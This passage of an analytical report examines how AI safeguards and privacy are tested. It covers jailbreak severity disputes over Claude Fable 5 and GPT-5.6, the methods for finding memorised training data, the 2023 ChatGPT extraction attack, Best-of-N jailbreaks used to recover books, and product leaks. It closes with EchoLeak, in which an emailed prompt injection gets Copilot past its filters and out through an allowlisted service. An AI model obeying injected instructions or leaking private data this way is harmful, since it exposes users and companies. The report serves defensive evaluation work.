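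Anthropic gave more detail on June 30, after two weeks of reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon. It had given the same problems to other models, and Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. All eight other models that Anthropic tried could do this too, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

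The June 12 statement mentions only the discovery of vulnerabilities, not the exploit code. The code complicates Anthropic's description of the case as "routine defensive cybersecurity work", because Anthropic's list of activities, published after the model's return, classifies exploit development as a "high-risk dual use" that Fable 5's classifiers should block. Still, an attacker gains very little from an exploit that eight other models can write.

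The same document contains a draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing beyond what their existing tools provide scores 0 and is not assessed further. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a famous software flaw. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell in December 2021 would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would score 0 now because every scanner already detects the flaw.

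By that standard, the answers in Amazon's report would probably score 0 or close to it. The approach is weak because it depends on what the finders happened to ask for. A method that gets an easy bug past the classifiers might also work on a hard one that no other model could find. Anthropic says the technique unlocked only one low-risk behaviour and no abilities unique to Mythos-class models. That may be right, but the comparison with weaker models can't prove it, because it covers only the bugs in the report. An official could reasonably have worried about the harder bugs, and the government has said nothing publicly to show that anyone tested them.

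The well-known security researcher Katie Moussouris sided with Anthropic. According to Huxiu's *美国政府强制关停Anthropic Claude Fable 5* (2026), she said that Amazon had used the model only to find flaws and write scripts to test the patches. She said defenders need to do this work, and she didn't consider it a jailbreak. She also feared that the episode would discourage people from looking for vulnerabilities and reporting them. Anthropic's side had invited her to give an opinion, so she wasn't a neutral judge. CAISI's support was more surprising, because it belongs to the same Commerce Department that issued the directive. Its researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

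Based on the public evidence, Anthropic has the stronger argument about severity. It named the models it compared and described what they could do, and other people can check at least some of that. But nearly all the technical detail comes from Anthropic, which wanted the order lifted.

The thousands of hours of testing had not failed by Anthropic's own standard, because the testers had looked for a universal jailbreak and Amazon's wasn't universal. But Anthropic and the government had not agreed on how severe a jailbreak must be before a model comes off the market, so a kind of jailbreak that Anthropic had predicted at launch was enough to shut the model down three days later.

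### The return

On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 came back the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier against Amazon's technique, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Users soon complained about restrictions on coding tasks and blocks on basic biology questions, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*.

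Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to search for security problems and deal with them, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to help write standards for later models. Anthropic's own list of commitments is longer and includes giving government testers expanded early access to models that advance the state of the art in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. Anthropic also promised to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and to supply staff and computing power for joint research.

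More early access may well find more flaws, but it probably would not have prevented this dispute, because the US government had already helped test Fable 5 before June 9. A shared severity scale would address the problem more directly, and Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

### Later tests of Fable 5 and its successor

By June 30 nobody had reported a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, and FAR.AI's July leaderboard didn't produce one either. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), an automated study from Italy, shows how a model with no known universal jailbreak can still give many harmful answers. Franco sent 7,826 harmful requests to each of three Claude models using two kinds of attack. In the first, a program tried several rewordings, kept the promising ones and built on them. In the second,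 it made one attempt to reword the request persuasively. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, classified the answer as harmful.

| Model | Repeated search | One persuasive attempt | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.52% | 3.00% | 5.76% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 5.02% | 0.42% | 2.72% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 8.75% | 7.63% | 8.19% |

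Fable 5's combined rate of 2.72% amounts to 426 harmful answers, which a program obtained without an expert's help. Each is a success on one request, and Franco didn't test whether a single method would work across most of a domain, so the study doesn't contradict the testers who found no universal jailbreak. The study also covered many subjects, such as misinformation and financial crime, outside the areas that Anthropic guards most heavily. Both Fable models had rates near zero for exploit development and ransomware.

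Much of Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 under repeated search came from replying less often. It replied to 56.1% of those attacks, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8. When the models replied, the attacks worked about equally often, at 9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8.

The newer Fable 5.1 did worst of the three. Anthropic released it on September 1 with "adjusted safety interventions", according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). The persuasive attempts were 18 times as successful on it as on Fable 5. Part of the increase may be due to Franco's use of a newer model to write the attacks on Fable 5.1. A newer attack writer could matter most for the persuasive attempts, where the attacker gets no feedback and has to succeed with the first draft. If even half of the increase comes from Fable 5.1 itself, a developer can't assume that a clean test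 of one version applies to the next.

### GPT-5.6 and testers with an inside view

OpenAI kept finding universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 until the model's launch in July 2026. The company used more than 700,000 hours of computing time on graphics chips to search for them automatically. It tested the best one on CyberGym, a collection of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model completed 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% without a jailbreak, so the attack barely reduced the model's ability.

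With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded 10.0% of the time at first and 0% after OpenAI strengthened them. Testing before release clearly helped, although the 0% result applies only to this attack.

Four private red-teaming organisations tested the model for more than a month from June 3, and OpenAI says it dealt with all their findings before launch. UK AISI tested the safeguards over several rounds, and OpenAI made repairs between them. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks in every round, often within hours. Some kept working throughout long tasks such as discovering vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and the jailbroken model seemed to keep its full ability on public hacking benchmarks. By launch, OpenAI had worked to block the specific methods UK AISI reported, but UK AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

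UK AISI's testers could see the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, the exact wording of the rules it applies, and the classifiers' verdicts as they arrived, whereas an ordinary attacker sees only that a request has failed. OpenAI doesn't report how long the same experts would have needed without this access. In Nasr and colleagues' experiments on a hidden check, inside information helped, but the attack usually worked without it.

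OpenAI reports that, on sets of deliberately difficult examples, its monitoring system caught 94.8% of the dangerous biology conversations but only 80.6% of the cyber ones, which may explain why cyber was the weak area. Dangerous cyber conversations are harder to identify because legitimate security work resembles an attack much more closely than most biology homework resembles weapons research.

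FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, a few days after launch and found no universal jailbreaks. OpenAI had already worked on the ones that UK AISI reported, and FAR.AI could not see how the safeguards worked. FAR.AI's result shows that a low-effort search with known tricks is unlikely to break the model, but UK AISI's skilled testers, who had a good view of the defences, could break each version they received.

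GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 rank level on FAR.AI's leaderboard, but UK AISI broke GPT-5.6 Sol and only made progress on Fable 5. UK AISI's results don't show that Fable 5 is more secure, because it had several rounds of testing with GPT-5.6 Sol and only a brief window with Fable 5 before its launch.

OpenAI assumes that any model will have some universal jailbreaks, so it doesn't hold a model back because another is likely to be found. It relies on further barriers, such as reviewing suspicious accounts and banning them. It had also found that GPT-5.6 couldn't carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target by itself. The government had forced Fable 5 off the market over what was, on the public evidence, a narrow jailbreak. A month later, GPT-5.6 went on general sale even though testers had found universal jailbreaks in every round. The severity of the jailbreaks alone would suggest the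 opposite outcome, but there are other reasons for treating the models differently. OpenAI had worked on the reported flaws before launch, and Anthropic considered Fable 5 the strongest model in the world at hacking.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

The most quoted evidence that safeguards are improving comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. The institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, but the effort required had changed greatly. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past one leading model's safeguards against biological misuse. Another model, released six months later, took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long.

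The expert broke the first model with a publicly known method but had to invent a new one for the second. The 40-fold increase in time is therefore roughly the difference between looking up an attack and devising one. It shows that the second developer had blocked the known attacks, which the developers of the models in the previous section had failed to do.

The figure compares two models in one of the best-defended subjects. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* makes the change sound more general by describing it as taking place "between model generations". UK AI Security Institute researchers found much less progress in other subjects, at some other companies and in open-weight models. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems. The hours measure how long it took to make a model comply, not whether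 its answers were accurate or whether a novice could use them.

The data also support Davies's point that models don't become harder to jailbreak just by becoming smarter. Differences in models' scores on a difficult science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how often attacks on them succeeded.

UK AISI's results from 2026 don't show the time needed to develop a jailbreak continuing to rise, at least for cyber. It developed a universal cyber jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept UK AISI from checking the final version. With GPT-5.6, the testers again often needed only hours, despite OpenAI's extensive automated searching.

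The safeguards may still have improved, because a team that has broken dozens of models starts the next one with better methods. If the testers and the safeguards improved at the same pace, the number of hours would stay the same, even though a novice might find the newer model far harder to break. To measure the safeguards' improvement separately from the testers', UK AISI would have to attack an old model with its current methods, or give a new model to people who have never tried to break one.

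Fable 5 may be the first exception to UK AISI's record of breaking everything it tests. But the test was brief and the experts were making progress, so there is only weak evidence so far that they would have failed with more time.

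## Testing for private data that a model has memorised

When a model produces a phone number, the tester can't tell from the output alone whether the model memorised it. The number may belong to a real person whose details were in the training data, or the model may have made it up. To find out which, the tester needs to know what was in the training data, and for most leading models only the developer does. Jailbreaks are easier to test for, because an answer that explains how to make a petrol bomb is enough to show that the safeguards have failed.

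### Why models memorise

In pre-training, a model reads text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Training then adjusts the weights to make the correct token more probable. General knowledge of language helps a model predict many tokens, but it doesn't help with the last four digits of a stranger's phone number, which a model can reliably get right only by memorising them.

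*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of the sequences in their training data. The more often a sequence appears in that data, the more likely a model is to memorise it.

Developers therefore remove duplicates before training, but this does not always reduce memorisation. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) generated a billion tokens from each of two versions of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. The version trained on the original data produced 1.28 million distinct memorised sequences, and the one trained on deduplicated data produced 1.31 million. They concluded that the deduplication had been too coarse. Removing duplicate documents can miss a paragraph that recurs in thousands of otherwise different ones.

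Larger models memorise more. In the same experiment, the LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters produced almost five times as many memorised sequences as the one with 7 billion. Training on the same text several times also raises the risk. This is a problem for companies, which often train a fairly small model for longer than is efficient because a small model is cheaper to run.

Fine-tuning can make a model memorise more private data. Günnemann, Laskov and colleagues warn in *Security and Privacy of Large Language Models*, the report of a November 2025 research seminar, that fine-tuning datasets such as medical notes and customer chats are small, which may increase leaks about individuals. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) shows that a model can memorise personal details even when it isn't trained to output them. For example, a model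 that a hospital fine-tunes to sort patients' notes by diagnosis could memorise names that appear in the notes but never in the answers.

### Extraction with known training text

The standard extraction test uses passages of 100 tokens from the training data. The tester gives the model the first 50 tokens (about 38 words) and checks whether it continues with the other 50. The extraction rate is the share of passages that the model completes. Nasr and colleagues report a rate of roughly 1% for many models.

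A match between a model's output and its training data is good evidence of memorisation, but a model can also produce some text because it is predictable. For example, a model could list the world's countries in alphabetical order without having memorised any particular web page. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) recommends running the same test on similar text that was not in the training data. A passage counts as extracted only if the model gives it a higher probability than predictability alone could explain.

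A failure to match is weaker evidence than a match. Most studies accept only exact matches, according to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), so a model that changes one word of a fifty-word passage passes the test. The usual test also gives the model only one try, in which it always picks the most probable next token, while an attacker can try many times and let the model vary its choices.

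The amount of memorised text a test finds also depends on the prompts. Nasr and colleagues compared two ways of finding memorised text in GPT-Neo 6B, whose training data is public. One prompted the model with the true opening of each passage. The other prompted it with random snippets of Wikipedia, then searched the output for anything copied from the training data. Together, the two methods identified 5,628 memorised passages in the sample. Prompting with the true openings missed 618 of them, about one in nine, while prompting with random snippets missed 3,211, more than half, even after the model had generated several hundred billion tokens. A developer with the training data can therefore find much more than an outsider who has to guess at prompts, but even the developer's test gives only a minimum for how much the model has memorised.

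### Planted canaries

A developer can also plant a secret and see whether the model learns it. Before training, the developer inserts an invented sentence containing a random number, called a canary, into the data. After training, the developer checks how probable the model considers that number compared with all the other numbers that could have been in its place. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues proposed a score for this in 2019, which they called exposure:

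exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the canary)

If the canary is a nine-digit number, there are a billion candidates, from 000000000 to 999999999. If the model ranks the planted number first, its exposure is log₂(1,000,000,000) − log₂(1), or about 29.9, the highest possible score. A canary ranked 1,000th has an exposure of about 19.9, which is still alarming because an attacker who can check guesses would need only a thousand. If the model has learned nothing about the number, its rank is random, and half the time its exposure will be below 1.

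The main advantage of a canary is that chance can't easily explain a high score. A number that the model never memorised would rank first once in a billion tests. *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs* (2026) explains that nobody can infer a random canary from the rest of the data, so recovering one shows memorisation rather than good general prediction. The extraction test has to establish separately for each passage that the model memorised it.

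A low exposure means that the model didn't noticeably learn that canary when it was planted that many times. The model could still have memorised a real address that appears on 200 websites. Developers can partly address this by planting some canaries once, others ten times and others a hundred times, to see how many repetitions it takes for the model to memorise one. But they have to plant the canaries before training, so nobody can run this test on a finished model that was trained without them, even with full access.

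### Membership inference

Membership inference lets a tester guess whether a document was in the training data without getting the model to reproduce it. It works because models usually give slightly higher probabilities to text they trained on than to comparable new text. The usual score is the AUC, the probability that the test ranks a randomly chosen training document above a randomly chosen new one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1.

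Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested five such attacks on models with up to 12 billion parameters. None scored above 0.6 on any kind of text except computer code. They suggest this is partly because models train on so much text, most of it used about once, that a single document leaves little trace. They also suggest that text outside the training data often overlaps with it. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in Wikipedia articles outside the training data also appeared in it.

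Some earlier studies reported scores of around 0.8, but they mostly compared older documents, which the model had trained on, with newer ones, which it had not. *Excess Separability* (2026) reports that a program can score well on such a comparison without using the model, just by recognising which documents are newer.

The five methods that Duan and colleagues tried needed fairly little computation, so a stronger method might have done better. The strongest established method, LiRA, trains many extra reference models, some with a given document and some without it, and checks which group the tested model resembles. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models to test LiRA. It clearly beat guessing, but its best score under normal training conditions was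 0.699, and it scored 0.553 on the largest model, which had a billion parameters. LiRA did much better when a model had been trained on the same data repeatedly. In one case, its score rose from 0.573 after one pass through the data to 0.797 after ten.

Hayes and colleagues then took the 1,000 documents that LiRA rated most likely to be in one model's training data. LiRA was right about 713 of them, compared with about 500 expected from guessing. But they couldn't realistically extract any of the 713. An attacker would need more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of extracting even the easiest one. An attacker can therefore detect that a model trained on a document without being able to extract the text. The two tests measure different risks, and passing one is little evidence that a model would pass the other.

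Little had changed by 2026. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) still calls LiRA the "gold standard", but LiRA requires training hundreds of extra models, which no one could afford at the size of today's leading systems. *Excess Separability* describes a single document's membership in the training data as close to undetectable in a fair test. Membership is easier to detect for a whole dataset, because a test can combine weak signals from thousands of documents. A hospital might therefore be able to show that a model had trained on its archive, even if no patient could show that their own record was in it.

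A score near chance is reassuring for a typical document, but it's an average, and a few heavily repeated documents could be much more exposed. The tests also define membership in the training data too narrowly for privacy testing. When Duan and colleagues changed a few words in training documents, the tests confidently classified the altered versions as new. But a patient's diagnosis is just as private if the model learned it from a slightly different sentence.

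### The ChatGPT extraction of 2023

In 2023, Nasr and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT. At first it looked very private. When they used the usual extraction prompts to generate 50 million tokens, only 0.02% belonged to passages copied from known web text, compared with about 0.85% for a model that had the same origins but had not been trained as a chatbot.

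They then found an attack that made the chatbot stop responding as a chatbot and produce raw text resembling its training data. For about $200, they extracted more than 10,000 distinct memorised passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. They checked 15,000 of the outputs against web data and found that 16.9% contained real personal information, such as names, phone numbers and email addresses. The outputs exposed details of dozens of people. One included the email signature of a real founder and chief executive, according to 404 Media's *Google Researchers’ Attack Prompts ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data*.

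The researchers didn't have OpenAI's training data, so they collected nine terabytes of public web text and searched it for matches. This search missed many of them. When the researchers checked 494 outputs by hand on Google, they found 150 on the web, compared with 70 in their own collection. They estimated that a richer attacker could extract as much as a gigabyte of training data, but they extrapolated that figure from other models, and it is much less certain than the 10,000.

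The researchers told OpenAI about the attack on August 30, 2023, and waited the customary 90 days before publishing on November 28. 404 Media later reported that ChatGPT had begun to flag the requests used in the attack as violations of its terms of service. Flagging them did not remove the memorised data from the model's weights. In their accompanying post, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, the researchers compare this kind of remedy to blocking one way of exploiting a software bug without fixing the bug.

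About 100 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. Several had noticed the strange behaviour by early August and posted about it, but they didn't realise that the text was training data. This is a weakness of relying on users to find privacy leaks. Users know that something has gone wrong when a model gives them instructions for a weapon, but they can easily mistake a stranger's email signature for part of the nonsense around it.

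### Which test would have caught it?

More of the usual testing on the finished chatbot would probably not have helped, because training the model to hold a conversation had hidden the memorised text without removing it. The researchers took 1,000 of the longest passages they had extracted, which they knew the model had memorised. They gave the chatbot the beginning of each one and asked for the next 50 tokens. It produced them exactly in 3.5% of cases, compared with 75% for the sibling model without chatbot training.

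So the most useful test before release would have been an ordinary extraction test on the base model, the version before a developer trains it to chat. OpenAI had that model and its training data, and the method was already public. The 75% figure somewhat overstates how well this test would have worked, because it comes from long passages that had already leaked once. But even a much lower rate would have shown that the model had memorised a lot of text, some of it personal.

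It would not have revealed the attack. OpenAI could also have argued that it is normal for a base model to leak memorised data, since chatbot training is meant to suppress some of what the base model would output. The researchers acknowledge this objection and recommend testing the base model, the chatbot and the whole service. SecureBio similarly tested GPT-6.2 Astra with and without its classifiers.

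A developer could also briefly retrain, or fine-tune, the chatbot to undo its chatbot training and then look for memorised text. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes how researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT in this way and recovered parts of *New York Times* articles from its earlier training. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the later version of the ChatGPT study, reports two attacks that undo a model's chatbot training. For companies that let customers fine-tune their models, fine-tuning is a realistic attack as well as a good test.

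### Books and personal data

The best evidence on more recent commercial models concerns books. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to recover thirteen books from four models in August and September 2025. They gave each model a short piece of the opening and repeatedly asked for more. Two of the models refused until the researchers used Best-of-N, the jailbreak that tries many slightly altered versions of a request. To avoid counting coincidences, they ignored any matching passage shorter than 100 words. These are their results for the first Harry Potter novel:

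| Model | Jailbreak needed? | Share of the book recovered | Cost of the main run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% | $1.37 |

Ahmed and colleagues warn against ranking the models by these numbers, because they tuned the settings for each one separately. GPT-4.1's low score also understates what it had memorised, because it refused to continue after the first chapter. The researchers recovered more when they restarted at the beginning of each chapter. As a check, they tried a novel published after all four models had finished training, and none could continue it.

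The researchers reported their findings to all four companies on September 9, 2025. Three months later, their method still worked on some of the systems. Two years after the ChatGPT case, developers were still selling models that would reproduce long stretches of their training data, in two cases without a jailbreak.

Harry Potter is close to the worst case, though. Most runs in the study recovered 10% of a book or less, even though the researchers had mainly picked books that an open-weight Llama model was already known to have memorised. A bestseller is copied and quoted on many web pages, while an ordinary person's phone number may be on only one. A model that can reproduce nearly all of a famous novel might therefore have memorised very few private phone numbers, so the percentages for books can't be used to estimate how much personal data a model has memorised.

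A model with a clean result on books could still reveal personal data. A name and a phone number are perhaps a dozen tokens long, while the standard extraction test requires 50 matching tokens and the book study requires 100 matching words. A model could give out a thousand people's phone numbers, each in a newly worded sentence, and score zero on both. Testers can't simply lower the thresholds, because a model can more easily guess short strings it hasn't memorised. For example, if a company's email addresses all follow the pattern firstname.surname, a model can work out an employee's address without having seen it. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) proposes a way to control for such cues.

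It can also be hard to tell whether an answer discloses anything. In *PrivacyEvalClaw*, Nakka, Wang and colleagues (2026) used 55 kinds of jailbreak to ask five models for personal details about 50 people, then compared automated judges with human labels on 350 of the replies. The best single judge agreed with the humans 80% of the time. A majority vote among twelve safety classifiers agreed 51% of the time, no better than chance. Some judges counted advice on how to find a person's address as a leak, while others counted only the address itself. The researchers' own system, which uses several tools before deciding, reached 85%, but it judges only whether a reply appears to disclose something. As far as the researchers know, the emails from which they took the people's names didn't contain the details they asked for, so a reply that counts as a disclosure may be made up.

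People also disagree about which memorised details are private. Günnemann and colleagues note that some people see no privacy violation when a model repeats what a person chose to publish. But much personal information is online without the person's consent, and people may delete a page after a company has copied it for training. Auditors also have to decide what they are protecting, which might be one document, everything about one person, or a secret that several people share.

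### What developers report and outsiders can check

Among the leading developers, Google has published the most direct measurements. Its 2025 technical report on the Gemini 2.5 models gives extraction rates much lower than those of earlier Gemini models, and reports that an automated scan found no personal information in the memorised outputs. Ahmed and colleagues nevertheless recovered three-quarters of a Harry Potter novel from the same model family without a jailbreak. Both findings can be true, because a model with a low average extraction rate over a huge training set may still have memorised some heavily repeated texts almost word for word. The average therefore can't rule out serious cases, and neither can the scan, which covered only the outputs that Google's test had already flagged as memorised.

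The system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, both from late 2025, mainly describe precautions. OpenAI says that it filters training data to reduce personal information, and it scores how the model responds to requests for personal data. Anthropic describes its data sources and says that it removes duplicates. Filtering and removing duplicates should reduce memorisation, but neither card gives an extraction rate, so outsiders cannot tell by how much. A good score for refusing requests would also have made ChatGPT look safe in 2023, when researchers extracted memorised training data from it.

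Outsiders can't easily run these tests themselves. For the standard extraction test, they need passages they know were in the training data. For membership inference, they also need similar passages they know were not, and LiRA requires enough of the data to train reference models. They can use canaries only if the developer planted some and reveals them. That leaves the method from the ChatGPT study, in which the tester extracts whatever text they can from the model and searches for it on the web.

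Searching the web for a model's output is least effective at detecting memorised text when that text is most private. A search may find a page that the model has reproduced from a public website. But if the model reproduces a customer's chat or a hospital record that the developer obtained privately, the web will have no match, and only someone with the private dataset could recognise the leak. A tester without it will probably conclude that the model made the text up.

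### Training with differential privacy

A developer can also limit memorisation in advance, by training in a way that keeps any single piece of data from having much influence on the result. Differential privacy makes this precise. Imagine training the same model twice, once with a given record and once without it. For any outcome an observer might look for, such as the model producing a certain phone number, the two probabilities must satisfy

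P(outcome with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome without it) + δ

and the same must hold with the two sides swapped. The smaller ε (epsilon) and δ (delta) are, the less the record can matter. To achieve this, the developer caps how far each record can move the weights at every step of training and then adds random noise, which drowns out what remains of any one record's influence.

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, an open-weight model with a billion parameters, trained this way from the start. Its ε is at most 2 and its δ is about one in ten billion. Since e² is about 7.4, training on a record can make any outcome at most about 7.4 times as likely. If an attacker tries to guess a nine-digit number that appears in one record, training on that record raises the chance of a correct guess from one in a billion to at most about seven or eight in a billion. For membership inference, an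 attacker who starts at even odds can become at most about 88% sure.

These limits are proven mathematically, so they also hold against attacks that nobody has invented yet. Failed extraction attempts can't rule out such attacks, however many are made. Google still ran the standard extraction test on VaultGemma and detected no memorisation. Tests remain worthwhile because a mistake in the training code could void the guarantee, and a canary with a high exposure would reveal that.

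The noise reduces the model's performance because it hides useful patterns along with private details, and compensating for it takes much more data and computing power. Google compares VaultGemma's abilities to those of ordinary models from about five years earlier. A company competing to sell the most capable model is unlikely to accept this loss of performance in its main product, though it might in a small model trained on medical notes.

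VaultGemma's guarantee also applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, not to each person. If someone's number appears in ten sequences, the factor of 7.4 is raised to the tenth power, giving nearly 500 million. With a billion candidates, that leaves hardly any protection. The model may still not have memorised the number, but the guarantee no longer rules that out. Repetition, which increases memorisation in ordinary models, therefore weakens the guarantee too. To prevent this, a developer would have to group all the data about each person before training, but nobody knows how to do that reliably with text scraped from the web, where the same person may appear under a full name, a nickname or only a phone number.

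## Data leaks from products and agents built on a model

Differential privacy limits what a model can reveal about its training data. It can't protect users' conversations after the model's release, because the company stores those in ordinary databases and logs. It also can't protect an inbox that an agent has permission to open. Several of the best-known chatbot leaks came from sources like these, and no extraction test would have caught them.

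### A crossed connection and an open database

On March 20, 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of strangers' conversations in their chat history, and OpenAI took the service offline. OpenAI attributed the fault to an open-source library that its servers used to fetch user information quickly.

The library kept a pool of connections to the stored data and reused each one for many requests. If a server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the answer, the answer stayed on the connection, and the server could return it for the next request instead. Usually the leftover data was the wrong type for that request and the user got an error, but sometimes the type matched and the user saw someone else's information.

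At 1 a.m. Pacific time that day, OpenAI made a server change that accidentally caused a surge of cancelled requests. Over the next nine hours, the bug may have exposed payment-related details of 1.2% of active subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version. These included names, email addresses, payment addresses and the last four digits of card numbers, but not full card numbers. OpenAI believes very few people's details reached anyone else, because a subscriber would have had to open a misdirected email or a particular account page during those hours. It doesn't say how many people were affected this way, and it says a few cases may have happened before March 20. OpenAI patched the bug before publishing its account later that week.

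The language model was working normally, so no test of the model could have found this leak. A test of the product could easily have missed it too, because a tester with a single account would have seen nothing wrong and the fault was rare until the cancellations surged. To find it, OpenAI would have had to simulate many users at once, give each one recognisable data, and check whether anyone received someone else's. Even that test could have found nothing before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, because the change that set off the leak came almost four months later. OpenAI has since added a check that stored data belongs to the user who asked for it, which a careful reviewer could have recommended without knowing about the bug.

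DeepSeek's leak in January 2025 was much easier to find. The cloud-security firm Wiz looked at DeepSeek's public web addresses soon after R1 made the company famous. Most of the roughly 30 addresses it found were harmless, but two led to a database that anyone could read and control without a password. The database held more than a million log entries, including users' conversations in plain text and secret keys for DeepSeek's systems.

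Wiz says the search took minutes. The logs went back to January 6, about three weeks before Wiz published its findings, but they don't show when the database first became reachable from outside. Wiz can't tell how many people the leak affected, because one person's chats can fill many log entries and Wiz avoided intrusive searches. Fortune (2025) reports that Wiz warned DeepSeek, and Wiz's chief technology officer told Reuters that DeepSeek took the database down in less than an hour. He also thought other people had probably found it, because it was so easy to find.

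That same week, Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania published their jailbreak test of R1. Their test found the jailbreaks and Wiz's scan found the open database, but neither could have found both problems. Wiz, which sells protection against mistakes like the open database, used the case to argue that the immediate security risks of AI come from the infrastructure around it. One unprotected database is weak evidence for that general claim, but it shows that a company can have a serious privacy failure unrelated to its model.

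### Shared links that became public pages

Many chatbots let users share a conversation by turning it into a web page with a link. In late July 2025, Fast Company reported that Google's search results included about 4,500 shared ChatGPT conversations. The users had ticked a box that made the chat discoverable, though many had apparently not understood what it meant. OpenAI withdrew the option within about a day. By then other people had made copies, and 404 Media later reported that a researcher had collected nearly 100,000 shared conversations.

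Three weeks after the first report, Forbes (2025) found the same problem on a larger scale at xAI. Grok's share button published each conversation on a page that search engines could list, without warning the user. Google estimated that it had indexed more than 370,000 of these conversations. Nolan (2025), in *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot*, reports that they included medical and psychological questions. The figure counts conversations rather than people, and many of the conversations were probably harmless. But xAI had seen the news about OpenAI and had still not fixed the problem in its own product.

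In both cases the software did what its designers intended, so a tester who pressed the button and opened the link would have recorded a pass. It would have been more useful to check who else could open the page. A reviewer could have done this in a few minutes by seeing whether the page was set to be left out of search results. This check is ordinary web work and needs no access to the model or skill at attacking one.

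These users had agreed to share their conversations, but the exposure can still count as a leak under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. She argues that people share information under the norms of a particular setting, so it isn't simply private or public. In her view, a disclosure is wrong when it breaks those norms. Whether it does depends on whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared. For example, someone who sends a friend a link to a conversation about depression has agreed to let that friend read it, but not an employer who finds the page through Google.

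### EchoLeak and the hijacked assistant

A workplace assistant may read a colleague's salary and a stranger's email in the same minute. By putting a prompt injection in the email, the stranger can get the assistant to send private information out of the company.

The software developer Simon Willison (2025) explains that a system is at risk of such a theft whenever it can read private data, reads text that an attacker may have written, and can send information out. He calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Information can leave in a web address that contains the stolen text, so the attacker may only need to get the assistant to produce a link or an image that someone's browser will load from the attacker's server.

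The best-documented example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their company's emails and files. Researchers at Aim Labs showed that an attacker could exploit it by sending an employee one email containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later used Copilot, it could retrieve that email along with legitimate material and follow the instructions. Copilot could then put private information in a web address that loaded automatically, sending the information out without the employee clicking anything.

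*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how Aim Labs got past Microsoft's defences against this: first a filter that looks for injected instructions, then a step that removes outside links, and finally a rule about which websites the page may contact. The rule failed because the list of permitted sites included a Microsoft service that could fetch outside addresses, and the data left through that service.

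Aim Labs contacted Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the repair in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Aim Labs published its findings on June 11. The flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity, but Microsoft says nobody exploited it, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Outsiders can't search Microsoft's traffic to check. If Microsoft is right, Aim Labs found the flaw before anyone used it to cause harm, but long after the product went on sale. Anyone else who found the flaw during the roughly four months before Microsoft finished the repair could have used it.

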